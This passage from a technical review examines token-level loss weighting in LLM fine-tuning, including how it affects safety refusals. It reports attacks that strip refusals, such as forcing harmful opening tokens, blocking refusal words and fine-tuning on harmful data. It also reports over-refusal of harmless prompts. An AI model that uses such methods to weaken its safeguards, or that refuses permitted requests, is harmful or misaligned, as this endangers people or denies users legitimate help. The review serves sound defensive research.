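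High loss on a single token is much weaker evidence of an error. Yu and colleagues took 1,000 mathematical solutions and inserted an irrelevant sentence from a general instruction dataset into the middle of 100 of them. The 10% of tokens with the highest loss contained 39.65% of the inserted tokens, about four times the share expected by chance. But only 3.25% of those high-loss tokens were inserted, so a filter that removed them all would have discarded about 30 original tokens for every inserted one.

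Loss was far more useful for finding corrupted solutions when averaged over a whole sentence. Yu and colleagues compared the average loss of each inserted sentence with that of an equally long stretch from the middle of each clean solution, and 77 of the 100 corrupted solutions ranked among the 100 with the highest average loss. Averaging probably helps because an irrelevant sentence starts with surprising tokens but then follows ordinary grammar, so many of its tokens are easy to predict. A single wrong digit doesn't provide a run of tokens to average over. The test also used off-topic sentences, and false statements may be harder to detect.

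### Confidence as a second signal

The spread of the model's prediction is a second signal. *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) filters out tokens with a large error norm, which is the length of the cross-entropy gradient over all the logits. As calculated earlier, this norm is about 1.4 when the model is sure of another token and about 1 when many tokens share the probability. An untrained model spreads its probability widely, so a threshold well above 1 removes almost nothing at the start of training, and the method needs no separate warm-up.

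They tested the method on English-to-French translation. They started with a million sentence pairs and added others in which the "translation" was a copy of the English source. The next table shows BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations. TaiLr is an older rule that gives more weight to targets with higher probability, much as DFT does.

| Copied pairs added, relative to clean data | Cross-entropy | Loss truncation | TaiLr | Error-norm truncation |
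|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| 10% | 34.9 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| 30% | 30.6 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 28.6 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 32.4 |

The error norm recovered nearly half of the lost quality at 50% noise, but at 10% all three robust methods did worse than plain training. The kind of noise mattered more than the amount. When Li and colleagues shuffled the words of the translations instead of copying the source, cross-entropy training lost only one point at 50% noise, which left little quality to recover. Both kinds of noise are cruder than the plausible errors in a modern fine-tuning dataset.

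Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), the method that Diao and colleagues built around confident conflicts, replaces the cut-off with a continuous weight. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the twenty most probable tokens, divided by 3.0, which is about the maximum entropy for twenty tokens. The weight is near 0 when the model gives one token almost all the probability, and rises to about 1 when all twenty are equally likely.

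In RankTuner, Yu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same two quantities. The method compares the target's rank in the model's prediction with the rank expected from the spread of that prediction. If the model gives one token a high probability and the text contains another, the target ranks lower than expected, and RankTuner treats this as a critical error to correct. The table compares the measures at two positions where the target has a probability of 0.05.

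| Position | Loss | Error norm | EAFT weight | RankTuner scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other token has probability 0.95 | 3.0 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 3.2 |
| Twenty tokens have probability 0.05 each | 3.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

EAFT gives the position in the first row a fifteenth of the weight of the position in the second, while RankTuner gives it about three times the second's weight. (For mathematics, RankTuner also multiplies its scale by the target's probability, as DFT does, which lowers both values.) Neither method distinguishes cases where the text is right from cases where the model is right. The first row could be a wrong label or, as with MiLe loss, a fact that the model gets wrong. The second could be a synonym, an unfamiliar name, or a wrong name where the model had no strong prediction for the name.

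Suppose that in the 1,000-token batch the model is sure of another token at each wrong position and undecided among five equally likely tokens at each informative one. EAFT then gives the wrong tokens 0.8% of the gradient and the informative tokens 93%, which is better than any rule based on probability alone. If instead the model favours no token at the wrong positions and gives a single rival token a probability of 0.8 at each informative position, the wrong tokens get 55% of the gradient and the informative ones 37%.

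The inserted sentences in the noise test resembled the second case. The tenth of tokens with the highest entropy contained 55.33% of the inserted tokens, more than the tenth with the highest loss, so a weight that rises with entropy would have amplified this noise. The top tenth by RankTuner's measure contained 26.39% of them, the lowest share of the three but still well above the 10% expected by chance.

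### What the entropy weight protects

Diao and colleagues trained three aligned models on 19,000 math problems, with solutions from a much larger model. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on math, then the average on three tests of general skill.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 63.5 / 78.1 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
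| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 39.4 / 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |

EAFT improved mathematics nearly as much as SFT and reduced general skill less. The pattern also held for training on using software tools and on medicine, where general skill fell from 86.1 to 84.5 with EAFT and to 81.3 with SFT. DFT did worse than SFT at mathematics on all three models, unlike in the earlier tests on base models. One possible reason is that these aligned models already wrote good solutions in their own style, so much of what they could learn from the larger model was in tokens to which they assigned low probability.

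The results are stronger evidence about forgetting than about label errors. Diao and colleagues kept only solutions with correct final answers, so most of the confident conflicts in their data were probably differences in wording or method. Nobody counted how many wrong tokens the weight suppressed.

They also tried removing the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. The mathematics score was 65.6, compared with 69.3 for the sliding weight, and they conclude that confident conflicts carry useful information. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of those conflicts, because the mask also removes confident predictions that agree with the text.

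Diao and colleagues warn against using EAFT to correct outdated facts, because it would treat each correction as a conflict and suppress it. For the same reason, a model that is confidently wrong would keep making its mistakes. This matters for any dataset meant to change a model's firm habits, such as answering dangerous requests without hesitation.

### Filters that use a reference model

A second model can supply information that the first one lacks. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) applies Rho-1's excess loss to fine-tuning, comparing the base model with a reference model made by fine-tuning the base model on 10,000 of the 50,000 instruction examples. Rho-1 keeps a fixed proportion of tokens from each text, whereas Token Cleaning ranks tokens across the whole dataset, so it can discard a poor example entirely and keep every token of a good one.

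A second version updates the reference during training. It splits the data into five parts, uses the latest model to clean the next part, trains on the remaining tokens, and repeats. Both versions keep 60% of tokens. The figures below are averages over seven general tests.

| Training tokens | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.9 | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| Random 60% | 49.4 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
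| Rho-1 selection | 51.5 | 58.6 | 53.6 |
| Token Cleaning, fixed reference | 52.0 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| Token Cleaning, changing reference | 53.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |

Random selection did slightly worse than using every token, so the gain comes from which tokens the method keeps. The gain is uneven across tests. For the 3-billion-parameter model with a changing reference, two-thirds of the improvement comes from two of the seven tests, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and TydiQA (questions in several languages).

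Pang and colleagues use "noisy label" to mean a wrong decision to train on a token. A "noisy" token may itself be correct, and is usually part of a stock phrase that the model learned in pretraining. Their theorem bounds the trained model's error by the rate of these wrong decisions plus a term that shrinks as the number of tokens grows. More data cannot reduce the first term, so they argue for filtering out noisy tokens. The benchmark scores support this argument, but they do not measure how many false statements the filter removes.

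Excess loss may even select some errors. Suppose a mistake recurs throughout the dataset, and the reference has learned it from the first 10,000 examples. If the base model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.01 and the reference gives it 0.3, the excess loss is 3.4 and the token ranks near the top. The method favours tokens the reference has learned to predict, whether or not they are correct. It should work best against isolated errors, which the reference cannot predict.

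A stronger reference model did not reliably help. When Pang and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct to clean data for the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.1% on ARC-C, a test of school science, but fell from 52.6% to 39.2% on TydiQA. The larger model itself scored only 21.6% on TydiQA. It was much better than the small reference at MMLU and BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but using it brought no gain on either. The benefit seems to depend on how well the reference has learned the particular data.

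Changing the reference during training adds another risk, which Pang and colleagues summarise as the poor getting poorer. Where the first round of training makes the model worse, its assessment of the next batch also becomes less reliable. On the 3-billion-parameter model, TruthfulQA rose from 45.5 to 51.1 over the four rounds of cleaning, while MMLU fell from 57.3 to 56.2. The decline is small, but their analysis predicts that skills or behaviours with few examples will suffer.

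In *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine three scores from the base model, without using a second model. The first score is the attention a token receives when the model processes the example. The second is novelty, defined as 1 − p. The third is the distance between the token's embedding and the average embedding for the subject, where an embedding is the vector that represents a token regardless of context. Their method, XTF, masks a token if any one score is very low, which for novelty means a probability above 0.95. Across seven models, XTF raised accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by up to 13.3% in mathematics and 13.7% in medicine.

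None of the three scores measures correctness. A wrong digit at p = 0.01 has a novelty of 0.99, close to the maximum. It also has the same relevance as the identical digit in a correct answer, because the embedding ignores context. If the 880 easy tokens in the example were just above the cut-off, masking them would raise the share of the wrong tokens from 14% to 20%. The novelty filter in effect mildly favours hard tokens. Its gains fit Jia and colleagues' earlier finding that trimming only the very easiest tokens can slightly improve on SFT, but those gains come from data with few errors to amplify.

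### A wrong token as context

The harm described so far comes from training the model to predict a wrong token. That token is also part of the context for every token after it, and changing the weight on its own loss doesn't change that. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated the two effects. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus and used separate versions of the text for the model's input and its targets, so a replaced token could appear only in the context, only among the targets, or in both.

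Yuan and colleagues used two kinds of replacement tokens. Random ones came from anywhere in the vocabulary, and predictable ones were tokens to which a small language model gave a high probability after the preceding text. GPT-2-large, trained on clean text, had an average loss of 17.4 on the random tokens, 6.6 on the predictable ones and 4.0 on the originals. They then trained models on 9 billion tokens under each condition and measured the rise in loss on clean text.

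Predictable errors did less damage than random ones when they were targets, as their lower loss would suggest, but more damage when they were context. The same reversal appeared in a second family of models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and in continued pretraining of Qwen3. At the 10% rate, predictable errors raised cross-entropy by 0.06 to 0.09 less than random errors as targets, and by 0.04 to 0.07 more as context. Much of the harm from a predictable error therefore comes from its effect as context, which the loss on the error itself does not measure.

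A weight of zero masks a token, removing it from the targets. Yuan and colleagues tested masking under ideal conditions, with the exact position of every predictable replacement known in advance. It did not undo any of the damage. On GPT-2, masking was 13% worse than training on the wrong targets, and on the second model it made almost no difference. This may be partly because masking discards a tenth of all targets without replacing them.

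The researchers got better results when they kept the loss on every token and added a learned marker to the input at each corrupted position, so that later predictions could take the corruption into account. This recovered 39% of the damage on GPT-2 and 41% on the second model. The method needs a list of the wrong tokens, which developers rarely have, but the result suggests that an error detector may be more useful for marking wrong tokens than for weighting them.

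Despite the mask's failure, masking random errors could well help, because they do more damage as targets than as context on 99.6% of the held-out passages. Yuan and colleagues did not test masking them. If it does help, rules that favour easy tokens would be a reasonable defence against garbled text but a poor one against fluent mistakes.

Rules that favour hard tokens have a further problem, because a wrong passage makes the correct text after it harder to predict. In a related test, Yuan and colleagues let a model write 32 tokens in the middle of a human text and then returned to the original. The loss on the first human token after the switch rose by 8.7 to 9.6, depending on how the model chose its words, but by only 6.4 when the 32 tokens were random. An increase of 8.7 divides a token's probability by about 6,000. Focal loss would give that correct token almost full weight, training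 the model to predict sound text from a misleading context. DFT would give it almost no weight. It is unknown which rule does less harm, since the experiments used no weighting rule other than the mask.

Errors in fine-tuning data can also differ from these replacements in that later text builds on them. If a worked solution contains the slip 7 × 8 = 54, the following lines usually use 54. These lines may be easy to predict because they are consistent with the error, and neither their loss nor their entropy would reveal that they are wrong.

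### Difficult pairs in preference training

In preference alignment, a label is wrong when an annotator swaps the better and worse responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alignment method, already gives more weight to hard pairs. Its loss is −log σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) and the gap g measures how much more the model favours the response labelled better over the other one, relative to a reference model. The gradient with respect to g has size 1/(1 + e^g), which is 0.12 for a pair with g = 2. Swapping that pair's labels would change g to −2 and increase the size of the gradient to 0.88, more than seven times as large.

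Hard preference pairs can harm training even when their labels are right. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that overly difficult pairs lowered performance across four models and two datasets. They attribute this to limited model capacity, since models with greater capacity could handle harder pairs. Filtering out the most difficult pairs improved win rates by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judges answers to general instructions.

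Qi, Xu and Jin give nearly the opposite advice in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (August 2025). They keep the pairs with the smallest gaps, which they regard as the most challenging, and their method outperformed five other selection methods while using 10% of the data. The two findings are compatible if a model learns most from pairs near the limit of its ability and is harmed by pairs well beyond it. The papers also define difficulty differently, and this one picks a small subset rather than removing an extreme from a full dataset. Both papers select whole pairs, so their findings apply to the weights of single tokens only by analogy.

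## How token weights affect refusals

Whether a model refuses a request usually depends on the first few tokens of its response. Researchers have measured where in a response refusals occur and how hard their tokens are to predict, but the effect of focal loss or DFT on refusal rates is mostly inferred from those measurements and the gradient formulas.

### The opening of a response

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two families of open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, on the 330 harmful instructions of HEx-PHI, a safety test. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful. The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

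They then took base models, which had no safety training, started each response with a phrase of this kind, and had the models complete it. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

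A base model can thus continue a refusal but seldom starts one, and alignment seems to supply mainly the start. The aligned and base models' predictions on harmful answers differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. Conversely, when Qi and colleagues made the aligned Llama model begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its responses were harmful.

Newer models also begin refusals with stock phrases. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary instructions appeared in only about 1%. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why training acts mostly on the opening. If the base model already continues refusals consistently,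 the later tokens of a refusal contribute only a limited gradient, both in SFT and at the start of DPO.

A model can begin to refuse a harmful request and still produce harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a coding model fine-tuned on harmful data. They grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal. Of the 32 requests with a probability of at least 0.9, the model began to refuse 22 and then produced harmful content. It did the same for 52 of the 68 requests with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Base models without this fine-tuning mostly finish a refusal once they start it, but harmful fine-tuning can evidently change that.

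Training can also make refusals depend less on a response's opening tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 256 safety examples. In half of these, on average, the refusal began partway through a harmful answer. When responses were forced to start with five harmful tokens, this training cut the rate of harmful responses from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model's win rate on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The turn from a harmful answer to a refusal is abrupt and almost never occurs in natural text, so its first token is probably very hard to predict. DFT would therefore give these examples little weight at the turn, where they matter most, although these experiments do not appear to have combined DFT with this safety training.

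### Raising and blocking refusal words

Refusals also rely on a small set of tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on safe responses to harmful questions. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how much more probability the aligned version gave it on average. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "provide", "assistant" and a comma.

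They then changed the logits of the top 50 tokens at every generation step, without any training, and measured how often the model complied with harmful prompts.

| Change during generation | Top 50 tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Logits raised by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Tokens blocked | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Raising a logit by 5 multiplies the token's odds by about 148. This would raise a token's probability from 2% to 75% if no other logit changed, so it is unsurprising that it nearly eliminated compliance. Blocking the tokens had a much smaller effect. The model still gave no harmful answer to 58.5% of the prompts, so it must have failed to comply in other ways, such as refusing in different words or giving an answer too confused to be useful.

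The 50 tokens are therefore close to sufficient for a safe response in this model, but not necessary. Wang and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens, which the first result supports better than the second. They say they altered the base version of the model. The aligned version complied with only 3% of prompts on the same test, so the 41.5% figure does not describe an aligned model that has lost its refusals.

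The experiment used only harmful prompts, but raising the probability of "I" and "cannot" at every step would probably make the model refuse many harmless requests too. The result suggests that putting extra weight on a few words during training could increase refusals sharply. A rule that reduced the weight of only those words might weaken refusals less than their prominence implies.

### Base models and aligned models

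The effect of a hardness-based rule should depend on which opening the model assigns a low probability. Suppose the model gives the first token of a response a probability of 0.02 and each of the next 29 tokens a probability of 0.9. The table compares the gradients on the target logits, with γ = 2 for focal loss.

| Rule | Opening token's gradient divided by that of one later token | Opening token's gradient share |
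|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.8 | 25% |
| Focal loss, detached weight | 941 | 97% |
| Focal loss, full gradient | 377 | 93% |
| DFT | 0.22 | 0.7% |

Focal loss can help teach a base model to refuse, but it can also help remove refusals from an aligned model, because it emphasizes tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In a base model, these include the start of a refusal. In an aligned model, they include the start of a compliant answer to a harmful request, so if such an answer enters the training data, focal loss concentrates on the token that replaces the refusal. DFT gives low-probability tokens little weight, so it would barely teach the base model to refuse and would mostly ignore the compliant opening in the aligned model.

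Adding refusals to the data may not restore the balance. Suppose an aligned model refuses a certain request with probability 0.98, and the data contain one refusal and one compliant answer to it. At first, the gradient from the compliant opening is 49 times that from the refusal under cross-entropy, and about 118,000 times under focal loss with a detached weight. Under DFT the two are equal, because p(1 − p) is the same for 0.02 and 0.98. These ratios change as training proceeds, and the calculation for mixed responses shows where training would settle.

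Focal loss makes the model learn the opening faster relative to other tokens, but not faster in absolute terms unless Adam or normalized weights restore the overall step size. DFT delays a change of opening but does not prevent it. If the model had only two possible openings and training adjusted their logits directly, DFT would need about 12 times as many steps as cross-entropy to raise the probability of the compliant opening from 0.02 to 0.5.

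Measurements support the premise about hardness on both sides. Zhang and colleagues calculated the loss of a base model, Llama-3-8B, on different safe responses to the same four harmful prompts, and the size of the gradient in its output layer.

| Training response | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Fixed but unrelated sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
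| Natural response written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.3 |

An average loss of 6.74 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.1%, so the fixed refusal was about as hard for the model to predict as an irrelevant sentence. The difficulty must extend beyond the first token, because one hard token among many easy ones could not produce such a high average. Once a base model has started a refusal, it may readily continue it, but not with this exact wording. In that case, DFT would slow the learning of the whole phrase.

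Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model, on harmful answers with ordinary cross-entropy and tracked the loss at each token position. The loss and gradient were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore already produces large gradients on the tokens that determine whether the model refuses, and a rule that gives hard tokens more weight would add to this effect.

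EAFT gives little weight to confident conflicts, which are tokens where the model confidently predicts something other than the training target. A compliant opening is such a conflict when an aligned model is nearly certain to refuse, so EAFT should preserve refusals better than cross-entropy does. But an aligned model may refuse a harmless request with the same confidence. EAFT and DFT would then give little weight to the examples meant to correct the over-refusal, whereas focal loss would concentrate on them.

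### Faster learning and lasting refusals

Learning refusals quickly can make over-refusal worse, because a model may learn the opening words of a refusal before it learns which requests to refuse. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Three of them refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did within 30. Giving the opening words extra weight could make this happen in even fewer steps.

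A refusal that a model learns quickly may not last. Zhang and colleagues found that a model could reproduce a fixed refusal almost perfectly after about 100 training steps, on new harmful prompts as well as familiar ones. It learned a fixed unrelated sentence just as fast. When they then trained Mistral-7B on harmless data, its rate of harmful responses rose from 23.9% to 86.5% if it had first been trained on fixed refusals, and from 10.5% to 70.1% if it had first been trained on natural safe responses. The natural responses worked better both before and after the harmless training, but that training removed most of the benefit of either.

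These results suggest rewriting the refusals instead of reweighting their tokens. A refusal worded in a way that is natural for the model has fewer very hard tokens, so the model can learn more from it under DFT and changes less under cross-entropy. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a related idea by rewriting safety data to fit the model's own style. For one dataset, training on the rewritten version reduced harmful responses on a safety test to 4.8%, compared with 17.1% for the original, and the model kept more of its reasoning ability. Neither experiment separates the effect of lower loss from other changes in the text, such as more explanation.

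### Tests that mask hard tokens

The main comparisons of focal loss and DFT with plain training do not measure refusals. The nearest evidence comes from work on forgetting, where researchers remove the hardest tokens from the loss and then test the model on skills the training data does not cover.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Selective Token Masking. Before training, an instruction-tuned model scores every token in the data, and the method drops those with a perplexity above 2.5. A single token's perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so the dropped tokens are those with a probability below 0.4. This removed 20% to 24% of tokens. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to its level before training, first on the training task and then averaged over other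 tasks.

| Model | Training task | SFT, trained task | Masking, trained task | SFT, other tasks | Masking, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Code | −2.2% | +3.2% | −34.7% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mathematics | −17.8% | +6.4% | −14.1% | −0.3% |
| Gemma 2 IT 2B | Code | −21.8% | 0.0% | −38.2% | +0.4% |
| Gemma 2 IT 2B | Mathematics | −22.8% | +7.8% | −36.7% | −2.9% |

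Masking almost eliminated forgetting. Ordinary SFT was a weak baseline because it made both models worse even at the task they were trained on, and a lower learning rate might have narrowed the gap. The other tasks were mathematics, code, database queries and science questions. Wu and colleagues tested safety only in supplementary experiments on fewer models.

If refusing behaves like the skills in this table, masking hard tokens would help an aligned model keep its refusals during harmless fine-tuning. It would also stop the model from learning new refusals whose opening tokens fall below the cut-off. Because the method scores tokens only once, those openings would stay masked even if the model later assigned them higher probabilities.

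In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a mask based on position rather than hardness. They fine-tuned an aligned model on a mixture of useful and harmful examples, leaving the first five tokens of every response out of the loss. A judge preferred this model's responses to harmful prompts over those of an ordinarily trained model, but preferred the ordinary model on general instructions. In harmful answers, the mask removes the same hard openings that a rule against hard tokens would suppress, but it also removes the openings of useful answers, which the model could learn from. Li and colleagues also found signs of lost safety at later positions, so masking a fixed number of opening tokens doesn't fully address the problem.

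### Limiting change at the first positions

Qi and colleagues developed a softer constraint for fine-tuning aligned models. It gives each target token the weight

w_t = 2 / [1 + (p_t / a_t)^β_t]

where p_t is the token's current probability, a_t is its probability under the aligned model before fine-tuning, and β_t sets the strength of the constraint. Training starts with p_t = a_t, so every weight is initially 1. The weight falls as the token becomes more probable than it was under the original model. It therefore depends on how far the model has moved, not on how hard the token is.

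β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token's probability has risen tenfold, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. Training on a harmful answer can start to change the opening tokens, but its effect on them weakens rapidly as their probabilities rise. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose rate of harmful responses was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

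| Training data | Harmful responses, SFT | Harmful responses, constrained | Task score, SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint kept most refusals even when all the training answers were harmful. It slightly reduced performance on two of the three useful tasks and reduced it more on mathematics. On Gemma, it did not reduce mathematics performance.

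Later tests found larger losses in accuracy. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 81.7% with SFT, but with the position constraint it was 56.0%, about the same as before training. The constrained model also still gave harmful responses to 80% of the prompts in HarmBench, another safety test. With Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, however, the constraint gave slightly higher accuracy than SFT. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 8.0% on GSM8K with the constraint and 35.1% with the paper's own method. Both papers used the constraint as a baseline for their own methods and may not have tuned it well. A large loss in accuracy is still plausible, because the first tokens of an answer also set its format and method.

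### Weights chosen by safety content

Several methods avoid the ambiguity of hardness by directly classifying tokens as part of safe or unsafe content. They need an outside source for that classification, and each source has its own drawbacks.

*Shape it Up!* proposes STAR-DSS, which takes its weights from a guardrail model, a classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The method divides each training response into short chunks. After each chunk, the guardrail reads the response so far and gives a probability V that it is safe. The loss on the tokens in that chunk is

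V × cross-entropy + (1 − V) × λ × KL penalty

with the original aligned model as the reference for the penalty and λ as a constant. On safe text, V is close to 1 and training is nearly ordinary SFT. On unsafe text, the model learns to match its old predictions. This is more than a weight of zero, because the penalty actively restores predictions that have drifted.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on entirely harmful data. The table shows the share of responses judged safe on HEx-PHI and accuracy on MMLU.

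| Method | Safe responses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.9% | 47.2% |
| Position constraint | 35.8% | 46.5% |
| Removing examples that the guardrail rejects | 56.4% | 47.3% |
| STAR-DSS | 72.1% | 47.3% |

Much of the gain over SFT came from using a guardrail at all. Removing the examples it rejected raised safety by more than 50 points, and weighting by chunk added another 16. Chunk weighting also depended less on the guardrail's quality. With a guardrail that missed more harmful examples, safety fell by 22.9% with simple removal and by 3.8% with STAR-DSS.

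The main drawback is the computation needed to run the guardrail repeatedly. A 300-word response split into ten-word chunks needs 30 evaluations, although the software can store and reuse the results. The method also offers no obvious protection against over-refusal. A needless refusal is safe text, so a guardrail would presumably give it a V near 1 and the model would learn it at full strength.

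TOSS, the method of Li and colleagues, uses two reference models instead. One learns from harmful examples and the other from useful ones. A token's score is

log(p_harmful / p_useful)

where the two probabilities are those that the references give to the token. The formula resembles Rho-1's excess loss, but TOSS discards the tokens with the highest scores. A token at 0.5 under the harmful reference and 0.05 under the useful one scores 2.3. A token that is equally hard for both scores zero, so an unfamiliar but harmless fact can stay in the training data.

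Li and colleagues used TOSS to mask the top 10% of tokens across a dataset in which about a fifth of the examples were harmful. GPT-4o compared responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way with responses from the same model after ordinary SFT, so a 50% win rate means no difference. TOSS won 87.5% of comparisons on HEx-PHI and 68.4% on general instructions. A refined version, which retrains the harmful reference model on the most suspicious examples it finds, won 93.8% and 68.9%.

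Part of this gain may come from disturbing the harmful examples in any way, since masking 10% of tokens at random won 65.0% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, though only 52.5% on another safety test. A win rate also doesn't show how often the model still complies with harmful requests, because a harmful response can win against a more harmful one. The comparison with random masking does support the choice of tokens, since both masks removed the same number.

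TOSS needed both reference models. With only the harmful one, it improved safety but reduced useful skill, and with only the useful one, it did not improve safety. The developer must therefore train two extra models, one of them deliberately unsafe. Models with the same tokenizer can share the resulting mask, so the reference models don't have to be retrained for each one. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) replaces the mask with a continuous weight, which removes nearly all of a token's gradient when a harmful reference model assigns it a much higher probability than a safe one does.

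A coarser method weights whole examples, treating every token in a response alike. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) gives an example more weight the closer it is to a set of safe examples and the farther it is from a set of harmful ones. Li and colleagues got much worse results when they averaged their own token scores over each example and discarded whole examples than when they discarded individual tokens.

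### Holding refusal words in place

PACT, Wang and colleagues' training method, keeps ordinary cross-entropy on every target token and adds a KL penalty that keeps predictions for the 50 refusal-related tokens close to those of an aligned model. The penalty gives more weight to tokens on which the base and aligned models differ more. The method does not involve finding harmful tokens in the data.

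The reference is weaker when the training answer is harmful, because even the aligned model gives refusal words less probability after a harmful request and the beginning of a compliant answer. PACT therefore mixes in a second prediction, which the aligned model makes without the user's request. This prediction gets more weight where the model being trained seems less certain about how to refuse, and its influence fades later in the response.

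The table below shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when a tenth of the training data was harmful. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench.

| Training task | SFT | Position constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 81.7% / 94.5% | 56.0% / 80.0% | 80.9% / 29.5% |
| Sentiment | 95.9% / 95.0% | 92.3% / 45.5% | 92.8% / 20.5% |
| News topics | 89.9% / 95.0% | 89.3% / 45.5% | 89.1% / 13.5% |

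PACT preserved far more safety than the position constraint and lost little accuracy, though in every case the model complied more often than the 7% measured before training. Changing the reference model's input evidently helped more than limiting the penalty to 50 tokens. On the news task, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left 73.0% of responses harmful, and limiting it to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69.0%. Weighting those tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from adding the reference model's prediction made without the request.

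The method requires two predictions from the aligned model at each position and a matching base model to identify the tokens. Wang and colleagues measured task accuracy and harmful compliance but not refusals of harmless requests. A penalty that keeps the probabilities of "I" and "cannot" from falling could also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use an even shorter list: "I", "cannot" and "can't". Their safety token regularization adds to the loss the squared difference between the current and original logits of these tokens at every position. One pass of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 0% to between 23.7% and 31.7%, depending on adapter size. When the penalty applied only to the logit of "I", the rate stayed between 0% and 2.9%. Regularizing just one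 word also kept the rate at 0% after training on harmful data, compared with 62.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

This result is surprisingly strong for such a small constraint, because a token's probability can change even when its logit is fixed. Suppose "I" has a probability of 90% and the first word of a compliant answer has 10%. If training raises the other word's logit by 5 and leaves the logit of "I" unchanged, the probability of "I" falls to about 6%, but the penalty remains zero. The penalty probably works by restricting changes to the parts of the network that the logits share. Consistent with this, it also stabilized training on common-sense questions. With a medium-sized adapter, average accuracy was 67.5% with the penalty and 50.8% without it, but with a small adapter the difference was only one percentage point.

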